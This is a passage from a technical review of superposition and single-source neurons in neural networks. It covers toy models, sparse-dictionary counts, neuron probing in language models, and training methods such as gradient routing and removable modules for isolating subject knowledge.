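per active source. At p = 0.02, this is less than 1% below the error of the simple solution. Squared error with a linear output therefore gives a network almost no reason to compute more than 50 of these functions. The absolute-value network escapes this limit because its outputs pass through a ReLU.

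Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and changed the loss. Heimersheim had also co-written the critique. With squared error, their network still computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all of them about equally well. One error of 1 and four errors of 1/2 add the same amount to a squared loss, but with fourth powers the four smaller errors add only a quarter as much, so spreading errors over many sources lowers the loss. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect.

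The trained network gave each source a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 sources. To test whether the sets identified the sources, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim transferred the activities of one source's neurons to another's. The strongest output then belonged to the second source in every pair they tested. Computing half of the functions perfectly gave 28 times the trained network's loss.

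This is good evidence that the network computes more functions than it has neurons, though imprecisely. According to Shi and colleagues, its responses are about a fifth too weak. The limit on squared error still applies, so the smaller errors on active sources must come with false readings on outputs that should be zero.

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a trained network with a similar code but a different pattern of errors. The network receives a few tokens from a large vocabulary and has to give each the same probability. It assigns each token a set of neurons, combines the sets of the tokens it receives, and gives a high probability to any token whose whole set is active. Most outputs are almost exactly right, but occasionally the combined sets contain the whole set of a token that was not in the input, and the network gives that token a high probability too. *Computation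 in superposition* reports that a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames only partly used the mechanism of a hand-built network.

### Neurons to spare for storage but not for computing

Eight neurons can store the eight sources on the cube without error. A layer needs at least 28 neurons for a linear readout to recover all 28 ANDs exactly, because no AND is a weighted sum of the others. The 14-neuron layer therefore has more neurons than it needs for storage but too few for exact computation. Whether a layer has enough neurons depends on how many functions it must compute, and these can greatly outnumber its inputs.

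Sharing neurons in this layer takes little extra energy. When two sources are active, three of the 14 neurons respond with the value 1, compared with one neuron in a layer that has a neuron for each AND. But the shared code has smaller readout weights, and the energy theorems compare codes whose readout weights are the same size. After adjusting for this difference, the two codes use the same energy for two active sources, and the shared code uses 11% more for three. The main drawback of sharing is the false readings of 1/3.

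With more than 28 neurons, the energy account can still favour one AND per neuron, although the ANDs are not range-independent because some combinations of them never occur. For example, if a dog appears with a car and the car with a tree, the dog must also appear with the tree. We can apply the exact condition of Dorrell and colleagues by treating the ANDs as the sources and assuming that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of them plus a baseline. For eight independent sources, the condition holds whenever p is below 1/28.

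Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, got a different result without an activity penalty, after training networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 sources, usually with three active at once. Every neuron had a substantial weight for every source, either slightly positive or more strongly negative, rather than connecting to only a few sources. To read an AND, the output added the activity of neurons whose weights for the two sources had the same sign and subtracted the activity of those whose weights had opposite signs. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per AND, the networks spread every calculation over the whole layer. Repeating this experiment with a penalty on squared activity would test whether saving energy makes different neurons compute different ANDs.

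## Which account describes large language models?

Nobody has a list of the sources in a large language model, so researchers have to judge the two accounts by less direct evidence: the geometry of the weights, attempts to extract the sources, and the responses of single neurons.

Almost all large language models are transformers, which can represent sources in the residual stream or in the feed-forward layers. The residual stream is a few thousand numbers wide and has no privileged basis. Each feed-forward layer reads from the residual stream, applies a nonlinearity to every neuron separately, and adds its result back to the stream. Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 feed-forward layers of 16,384 neurons each, or 524,288 neurons in total. The energy account makes predictions only about the feed-forward neurons, but sources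 can outnumber dimensions in either place.

### Overlap and loss in the output layer

The most quantitative evidence concerns how a model's loss falls as the model gets wider. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) started from the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 sources of equal importance but different frequencies. They varied the weight decay to control how many sources the network represented, and also tried the reverse of weight decay, a term that pushes every source's direction vector towards length one.

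With enough weight decay, the network represented only about as many sources as it had neurons, mostly the frequent ones. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. With little or reversed weight decay, nearly every source had a direction of substantial length, which they call strong superposition.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped sources. Active values were uniform between 0 and 2, so their average square is 4/3. If the network keeps the n most frequent sources, the loss is about

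$$\frac{4}{3}\sum_{r > n} p_r ,$$

where $p_r$ is the activity probability of the source with frequency rank r. If $p_r$ is proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$, with γ above 1, the loss falls in proportion to $n^{-(\gamma - 1)}$. At γ = 1.2, ten times as many neurons lower the loss by only 37%.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap. When sources greatly outnumber neurons, the average squared overlap is at least about 1/n. The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so ten times as many neurons cut the loss to about a tenth. In the trained networks, the loss fell roughly as 1/n for a wide range of frequency distributions. When γ was above about 1.5, it fell faster, with an exponent of 2(γ − 1). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarest sources, which the network packs together with large overlaps and which cause most of the loss.

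They then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. A language model's output layer has one direction for each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The score of a token is the product of its direction with the final state of the residual stream. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as sources, which gives more than 50,000 sources in at most a few thousand dimensions. Every token had a direction well above zero length, and the average squared overlap roughly followed 1/n. They measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

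$$L = \frac{C}{n^{a}} + L_0 ,$$

with a separate constant $L_0$ for each family and collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

Weak superposition would make the loss fall much more slowly as width increases. Token frequencies follow a power law with γ close to 1, so if an output layer with 1,000 dimensions represented only the 1,000 most frequent of 50,000 tokens, it would miss about a third of all token occurrences. Doubling the width would reduce that share by about 18%, whereas the fitted exponent implies a 47% reduction in the width-dependent part of the loss.

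The overlap test is easier to pass than it looks. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot be lower than 0.00098, and random directions average 0.001. An untrained output layer would therefore give almost the same result. The test does rule out a layer in which most tokens cluster around a few directions.

Lengths above zero are also weaker evidence here than in the storage model. A storage network can drop a rare source with little error, but a language model needs directions to lower the scores of all the tokens that do not come next. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why language models show strong superposition even though developers usually train them with weight decay, which works against strong superposition in the toy model. They also point out that up to about n²/2 directions in n dimensions can have uniformly small overlaps.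 The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so this limit is about 295,000, far more than its roughly 50,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The fall in loss is better evidence, but the wider models in these families are usually also deeper. Liu and colleagues accept that part of the loss comes from processing in the layers, and their explanation requires that part to fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis covers only the output layer. Tokens are also an easy kind of source to pack together, because only one token comes next, and sources that never occur together can share dimensions without error.

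Guo and colleagues found that their toy models follow the 1/n law only once the models are wide enough to represent every source. They report that Sarkar and Deka (2026) found a matching limit in language models. When Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger one, the loss stopped improving for models below a critical width, and that width followed the formula from the toy models. Together, these results are good evidence that tokens share dimensions in the output layer and that a model that is too narrow leaves sources out, but they do not show how any single neuron behaves.

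### Counting sources with sparse dictionaries

The most popular way to look for sources inside a model is a sparse dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity x of a layer and computes

$$z = \sigma(Ux + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c ,$$

where σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The list z has many more entries than x, and training keeps most of them at zero while making $\hat{x}$ close to x. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is a candidate for a source direction.

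These dictionaries are far larger than the layers they describe. Researchers have trained dictionaries with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on GPT-2, whose smallest version has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. That is about 43 and 171 latents per dimension. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active.

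Capacity is no reason to reject a count in the millions. By Vompa's formula, if errors below 1/2 are acceptable, about 3,460 dimensions are enough for 12 million sources with 20 active at once. With 100 active, about 17,300 are enough.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), as in other work of this kind, the number of latents is the width of the dictionary, which researchers choose. It therefore doesn't measure the number of sources. A dictionary trained on a layer with fewer sources than neurons would still have as many latents as its designers gave it. Counting only the active latents helps a little, but that count depends on the training method. Up to 90% of latents in large dictionaries went unused without special measures to prevent this, compared with 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary, which used such measures.

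The method also assumes that each source is a single direction and that few sources are active at once. If the first assumption fails, the count can grow without limit. Suppose a layer represents one angle, such as a compass bearing, as a point on a circle in two dimensions. A dictionary that uses one latent at a time leaves about 3% of the squared activity unexplained with ten latents and about 0.03% with a hundred, but the layer still represents only one angle. Language models seem to contain such shapes. Shi and colleagues describe circular representations of days, months and years, although compressed one-dimensional sources with the right correlations can also produce a circle.

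The second assumption can distort the count even when every source is a single direction. A latent for a frequent combination, such as a dog with a car, lets the dictionary use one latent instead of two. Training rewards using fewer latents, so a dictionary may include combinations alongside, or instead of, their parts.

Shi and colleagues collect several results showing how much a dictionary can reflect its own training. In one case, a dictionary trained to reconstruct activity used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's later activity and output used two. Removing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's predictions. In another study, dictionaries whose directions had hardly moved from random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

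A single latent can also respond to unrelated meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* examined words with two such meanings, such as "bank", and found that 18% to 36% of the latents active for these words responded to both meanings alike. A dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same percentage. One latent in a GPT-2 dictionary responded alike to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs.

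One reply is to give up the absolute count and use dictionaries only for comparisons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calculates an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over the latents. If 100 latents are equally active, the number is 100. If one has half the activity and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is about 20. The paper describes this number as a proxy for the complexity of a representation, not a literal count. It can be used to compare two layers or two stages of training, but not to show that a layer has more sources than neurons.

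Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a stronger defence. They assume that a model's activity is a sparse combination of fixed directions and work out what dictionaries of different sizes should find. They prove that, if enough combinations of sources occur, any smaller dictionary that describes the activity exactly must use at least twice as many directions on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common sources, rather than blends of sources, if its sparsity is set correctly.

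Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would be convenient, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word to cancel the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once each sometimes appears alone.

The theory's predictions contradict the common complaint that larger dictionaries just split latents into narrower ones. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers.

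| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Latents in small dictionaries reappear in all larger ones | About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share latents | 26% to 59% matched between pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Large dictionaries recover both general and specific properties | Recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes at every level of three hierarchies, such as geography |

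In some cases a general latent disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further, which the theory also predicts. These results make it hard to dismiss latents as arbitrary products of training, but they are weaker evidence about the number of sources. The theorem rules out smaller exact dictionaries but not larger ones that use at least as many directions per input, and a larger dictionary would inflate the count. The 70% is also about 2,900 latents, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of one of the two models' embeddings. Peng and colleagues treat the true number of sources as unknown and probably very large. Dictionaries therefore recover some stable structure, and probably real sources, but the claim that sources greatly outnumber dimensions rests more on how many things there are to know about language than on any count of latents.

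### Shared neurons early, dedicated neurons in the middle

Examining single neurons is the most direct test of the energy account. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text from the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each classifier used only a few neurons, sometimes just one. If one neuron is enough to detect a property, that neuron may be dedicated to it.

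In the early layers, they looked for 21 compound terms such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a term almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest responses in a sample of 10 billion tokens were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

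The model can still identify a term by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all responded to "social security" but otherwise responded to mostly different phrases. None was reliable alone, but their sum separated the term almost perfectly from all the other word pairs the researchers observed. This resembles the pair code for ten sources in five neurons. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues learned that code without an energy cost, so finding a similar code in a language model is not evidence of an energy cost.

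The weights support the same conclusion. A neuron that responds only when several inputs coincide needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to only one kind of text. One was active on French text, another on code in the programming language Go, and another on US patent documents. Switching off such a neuron made the model worse at predicting that kind of text and barely affected its predictions on other text. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, so it may spread the same function across several French neurons, or it may depend less on any of them.

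Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about calling these neurons single-source, because a neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in a random sample of text. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with high accuracy, but titles caused fewer than half of its responses, and section headings caused the rest. Titles and section headings could count as one source, "heading", or as two.

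Claims that sources share neurons have similar problems. If three neurons together identify living female footballers, each might carry just one simpler source, such as being alive, being female or playing football. Gurnee and colleagues ruled out some, but not all, explanations of this kind for compound terms, and they did not try to show that a layer had more sources than neurons.

Shared word forms can also make early layers look more mixed than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared activity for the same word used with different meanings to activity for different words with the same meaning. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activity overlapped more when the word was the same than when the meaning was the same. In GPT-2, a measure of the excess overlap due to word form fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Correcting for this excess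 reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had marked as mixed. This modest correction does not explain the compound-term neurons, which respond to phrases with no word in common.

Selectivity does not rise or fall steadily with depth. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) identified the 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 most selective for each of several personality traits. These neurons were concentrated around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, with differences between traits. Because the number of neurons was fixed, this result shows where the most selective ones are, but not how many neurons are selective or whether they also respond to other things.

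### How well the assumptions fit

Both accounts depend on conditions that researchers can compare with an ordinary language model.

| Condition | Account that uses it | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons are special directions | Energy | True in feed-forward layers, false in the residual stream |
| Activity cannot fall below zero | Energy | Nearly true for some neurons, false for others |
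| Training penalises activity | Energy | Usually false |
| There is a neuron for every source | Energy | Probably false |
| Most sources are sparse | Superposition | True for tokens, probably true in general |
| The network may make errors | Superposition | True |

The Pythia models use GeLU, whose output never falls below about −0.17, so strong activity must be positive, as with ReLU. Near zero, however, GeLU is almost linear, and inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 give 0.054 and −0.046. A neuron could stay in this range and track both increases and decreases in a source without a baseline, if later weights were large enough to amplify its output. Many newer models, including Qwen2.5, multiply each neuron's activity by a second weighted sum of the inputs. The product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so the argument about baselines does not apply to these neurons.

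The missing activity penalty is a bigger problem for the energy account. Developers commonly use weight decay, which also reduces activity by making weights smaller, but it does not penalise mixing as an activity penalty does. If two sources reach a layer along separate directions of equal length, a neuron that follows both with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ has a squared weight of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is also the total for two separate neurons with the same weights. The energy argument depends on the baseline, which the penalty on input weights leaves out.

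Even a real activity penalty might do little to discourage sharing, because the sources are so sparse. If token frequencies are inversely proportional to rank in a vocabulary of 50,000, the token with rank 1,000 makes up about one in 11,400 tokens. For independent sources with p = 0.0001, a neuron could carry the sum of about 13,300 of them before sharing doubled its energy. Interference would make so many sources indistinguishable, so it would limit sharing long before energy did.

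The conditions of the superposition account therefore describe language models better. Its toy models still leave out most of what a transformer does, and they compress sources into a smaller layer, whereas a transformer's feed-forward layer usually expands the residual stream. But even with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, a layer still has fewer neurons than sources if it handles hundreds of thousands of phrases, facts and patterns.

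### A mixture of the two codes

A language model could use different codes for different sources. Frequent or important sources could have neurons that respond to almost nothing else, while the rare sources, which are the majority, share neurons. The toy models lead us to expect this. In the large networks of Guo and colleagues, a more frequent source received a larger share of the available dimensions, which reduced the interference from other sources. The network therefore needed a less negative bias to filter that interference out.

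The contrast between French neurons and phrase neurons fits this picture. There are few languages and a vast number of phrases, and the language of a passage affects the prediction of almost every token in it. These differences are more likely to explain why languages have dedicated neurons while phrases share them than the fact that two phrases of the same length can't end at the same token. A passage is usually in one language, so languages rarely occur together either.

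Dedicated neurons alone do not support the energy account, since the superposition account also predicts them for important sources. But only the energy account predicts that two sources with plenty of neurons available will start to mix when their extreme values stop occurring together, even if they remain equally frequent and important. None of the neuron studies described here varied the training text in this way.

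Model size provides another test of the mixed answer. A larger model should have room for more sources with their own neurons, but it may also represent many sources that a smaller model does not. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for programming languages and facts about people, a small number of neurons became more informative in larger models. Results for parts of speech and compound terms changed little. A broad property may also split, so that a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting where a smaller one has a single neuron for capital letters. On average, detecting a property took fewer neurons in larger models.

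Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the question to language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters by looking for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and matched a neuron in one with a neuron in the other if each was the other's most strongly correlated partner. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size.

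In trained models, the number of recurring neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The total grew about 50-fold from the smallest models to the largest, from 40,000 neurons to 2 million, so the recurring neurons became 7 to 15 times as numerous, while their share of all neurons fell to between 14% and 31% of its original value. In larger models, the recurring neurons also became more selective and more specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics, while the other neurons remained less selective.

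Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which sources compete for neurons. An important source dominates a neuron, so different networks end up with similar neurons for it. Less important sources mix in ways that differ between networks. A rough calculation shows why the share would shrink. Suppose the importance of the source with rank r is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with β above 1 so that the total importance of all sources is finite. If the less important sources spread evenly over N neurons, the background on each neuron is proportional to 1/N. A source stands out when $r^{-\beta}$ is larger than some multiple of 1/N, so roughly $N^{1/\beta}$ sources stand out. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

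*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It sampled 1,000 random neurons from models of each size and measured how much each neuron's top property stood out from the others. The difference was smaller in larger models, which the paper interprets as single-source neurons becoming less prominent with scale.

The two findings can both be true, because they concern different neurons. If larger models have more selective neurons but a smaller share of them, a random sample from a larger model contains fewer, and the average neuron looks more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best neurons for each property, and such a search can find better ones when there are more selective neurons, even if their share is smaller. The mixed answer predicts all three results. It remains an interpretation, since neither a match between models nor a high score for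 one property proves that a neuron carries only one source. The language models that Gurnee, Dravid and their colleagues studied all date from 2024 or earlier, and it is unknown whether the same trends continue in the much more capable models of 2026.

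## Can training give a crowded network single-source neurons?

Changing one condition during training can separate the two accounts more easily than comparing finished models of different sizes, which differ in several conditions at once. Researchers have added neurons, limited the connections between them, switched most neurons off for each input, and reserved some neurons for chosen subjects. If mixing comes from a shortage of neurons, adding neurons should reduce both mixing and errors, and forcing single-source neurons on a layer that is too small should increase its errors.

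### Adding neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* uses toy networks in which the number of neurons can vary while the task stays the same. The input has 512 sparse sources, with eight active on average. A fixed random projection compresses them into 64 numbers, and a layer of ReLU neurons with a linear readout has to recover all 512. A neuron counts as single-source if one source accounts for more than 99.9% of its total response when the sources appear one at a time.

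With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached almost the same loss but learned very different codes. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the sources. At the highest rate, 503 sources had one neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly single-source. Spare neurons therefore made single-source neurons possible, but having them made little difference to the loss, and the course of training determined which code the network learned.

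The single-source neurons had moderately negative biases, which suggested a way to produce more of them. The researchers started the biases at about −1, so that no neuron responded at first, and then slowly shrank them until some did. This gave mostly single-source codes at every learning rate. The effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons for 512 sources | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with an ordinary start |
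|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

This fits the view that mixing helps when a layer has too few neurons, although avoiding it hurt performance only slightly even then. Adding neurons also lowered the loss, but made little difference once neurons outnumbered sources.

Some mixing remained however many neurons were available, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain it. Networks with negative starting biases kept 65 neurons that responded to most sources when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together these neurons pass an approximate copy of the input to the output, which adjusts the network's confidence in its readings.

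Wider layers need more computation. The researchers tried to reduce this by keeping only a random selection of connections, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

### Limiting connections

A network can instead learn which connections to keep. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activity, allowing only about one activation in four to be nonzero.

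A limit on connections discourages a network from spreading a source over several neurons, but it doesn't by itself stop two sources from sharing one. Suppose two sources arrive on separate inputs. Two single-source neurons need two input connections, and so does one neuron that carries both sources. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, so that each of two neurons mixes both sources, it needs four. A wider layer with the same total number of connections has fewer per neuron, which leaves less room for sources to share a neuron.

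Gao and colleagues found that making a model of fixed size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and improved its predictions.

Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits by writing 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and removing as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss on each task within a set limit. At the same overall loss on Python code, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense one. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

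The language-model experiment measures circuit size mainly by the number of connections, which could fall just because a sparse network has fewer connections everywhere. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this problem after pruning a vision transformer, a model that processes images. The pruned circuits had far fewer weights, but they used as many nodes as before and shared as many of them. Pruning a trained model differs from training a sparse one, so this result does not refute the language-model experiment. But it does make the circuits that people have traced by hand more convincing evidence than the factor of 16.

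One such circuit closes strings. One of its channels detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. This second channel can be seen as carrying one source with two values or two mutually exclusive sources that share it without error. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. A circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated, with 283 connections from six channels. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although less than in dense models.

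*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Limiting connections therefore seems to separate computations, but it is very inefficient and doesn't remove all mixing.

### Switching most neurons off

A mixture-of-experts model has many neurons but uses few of them at once. It replaces a feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. Sources in different experts can interfere only if the router selects both experts.

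In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a version of the storage model with 100 sources and 20 hidden dimensions. They compared a dense network with networks that divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension represented fewer sources. The dense network's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower at any given sparsity, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased.

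This is limited evidence about neurons, partly because the mixtures used only four or five dimensions for each input, while the dense network used all 20. The mixtures therefore had less room for sources that were active together. In a smaller example with 20 sources and six dimensions, the dense network represented ten sources and the mixture eight, so experts may reduce sharing partly by leaving sources out. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, but less superposition need not produce single-source neurons, because their hidden layers, like those of the original storage model, have no privileged basis.

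Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested neurons directly in 12 language models. They used classifiers like those of Gurnee and colleagues to detect 58 properties of text from between one and 64 neurons. Classifiers using a single neuron often did almost as well as those using many in mixture models, but much worse in dense models. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts also tended to have more selective neurons.

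The comparison is probably biased towards the mixtures. For the mixtures, Herbst and colleagues used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also chose the best expert for each property, which gave the mixtures more chances of having a good neuron. A neuron that separates two kinds of text within one expert's narrow range might fail on a wider range. Still, this narrowing could also reduce mixing in practice, since each expert has fewer sources to tell apart.

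### What deleting a neuron removes

Developers may want to isolate only the knowledge they might later remove, rather than separate every source. Shared neurons make this difficult, and *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) describes the same problem for parameters that hold information about several training examples.

This depends on the number of neurons. Suppose, for example, that a layer has ten equally important sources and five neurons, and each neuron can carry at most two sources, stored as opposites. If the sources are like those in the earlier two-source example and p = 0.1, the average squared error is 0.0017 for a source that shares a neuron and 0.031 for a source with no neuron.

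Someone wants to be able to remove one source, the target, by deleting its neuron. The table gives the total error on the other nine sources.

| Layer | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Five neurons, all shared | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| Five neurons, one reserved for the target | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Six neurons, one reserved for the target | 0.013 | 0.013 |

In the first layer, deleting the target's neuron also removes the source that shares it, whose error rises about 18-fold. Reserving a neuron for the target prevents this, but leaves four neurons for the other nine sources, and four can carry only eight. The network loses a source either way. With a reserved neuron, it loses one from the start, while the target is still in use, but it can drop the least important one. With a sixth neuron, the network can reserve one for the target and still carry the other nine sources.

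If reserving neurons for a subject worsens performance on everything else, neurons may have been in short supply. In a real network, performance can also worsen when neurons are plentiful, because isolating a subject prevents the rest of the model from learning from that subject's text.

### Reserving neurons for a subject

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to reserve neurons during training. Training normally updates all the weights using a gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by zero or another chosen number, depending on the data. For example, training on text about viruses can then update only the neurons reserved for virology. The model still uses all its neurons to make predictions.

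In a first test, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty on absolute activity. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reproduce 5 to 9, but gave nearly the same output for all images of 0 to 4.

Separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The model could still use the reserved neurons for ordinary text, and it had come to depend on them.

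Brief further training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. The researchers then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two examples. At best, this left the loss on biology text 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement hardly changed the result, so the deletion had removed more than those words.

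In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) addressed the dependence on reserved neurons by switching those neurons off for some of the other text during training, so that the model learned to work without them. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

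At the same loss on other subjects, the model after deletion was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. One reason is that articles on other subjects also contain biology, which filtering whole articles misses. When Shilov and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge, the model needed 350 training steps to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model. A model that had lost its biology knowledge through unlearning after training needed only 50.

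The drop in performance on general subjects was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation. That percentage is larger than the share of neurons reserved, but it doesn't measure the effect of a shortage of neurons, because biology articles no longer trained the rest of the network and the new procedure changed how the model learned from other text.

Knowledge from unlabelled text can also collect in the reserved neurons. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled and could update the whole network. After the reserved neurons were deleted, the model's Spanish was only as good as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved neurons reduce the error on a subject, training pushes the other neurons less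 to learn it. This leakage into the other neurons was lower in larger models, even though the reserved part stayed the same size.

### Adding modules to larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each subject its own removable group of neurons, called a module, in every feed-forward layer. In a small model trained on children's stories, they narrowed the shared part of each layer from 2,048 neurons to 1,856 to make room for a 192-neuron module. The model had four modules, one per story topic, and at most one was active at a time.

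They measured what fraction of an ordinary model's training was needed to reach the same loss as each model. A value of 0.94 means that the model's loss equals the loss the ordinary model had reached after 94% of its training.

| Method | Shared topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after an attempt to restore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
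| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model trained on filtered data still scores 0.78 on the removed topics, because it learns most of the same language from stories on other topics. Deleting a module therefore has nearly the same effect as never training on the topic, but it doesn't remove all of the model's ability on that topic.

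Another experiment helps separate the effect of having fewer shared neurons from that of isolation. Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a reserved topic could also update the shared neurons. The shared topics scored 0.90 and the removed ones 0.69 when it never could, compared with 0.97 and 0.89 when it always could. The shared part had the same width in both cases, so in this model, losing about 9% of the shared neurons explains at most 0.03 of the shortfall. Preventing shared learning explains most of the rest.

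In a model with 800 million parameters, the researchers kept the shared part at its full width of 6,400 neurons and added modules of 640 neurons for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run gave about the same results as training five models on differently filtered data. The method still closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and as size increased, knowledge of the removed subjects fell further below the ordinary model's.

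When half the text had no label, the modules removed the chosen subjects more effectively than filtering did. Scores on those subjects were 0.60 with the modules and 0.85 with filtering, while scores on general text were 0.96 and 0.99. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that filtering can also withstand labelling errors if developers use enough computation in training.

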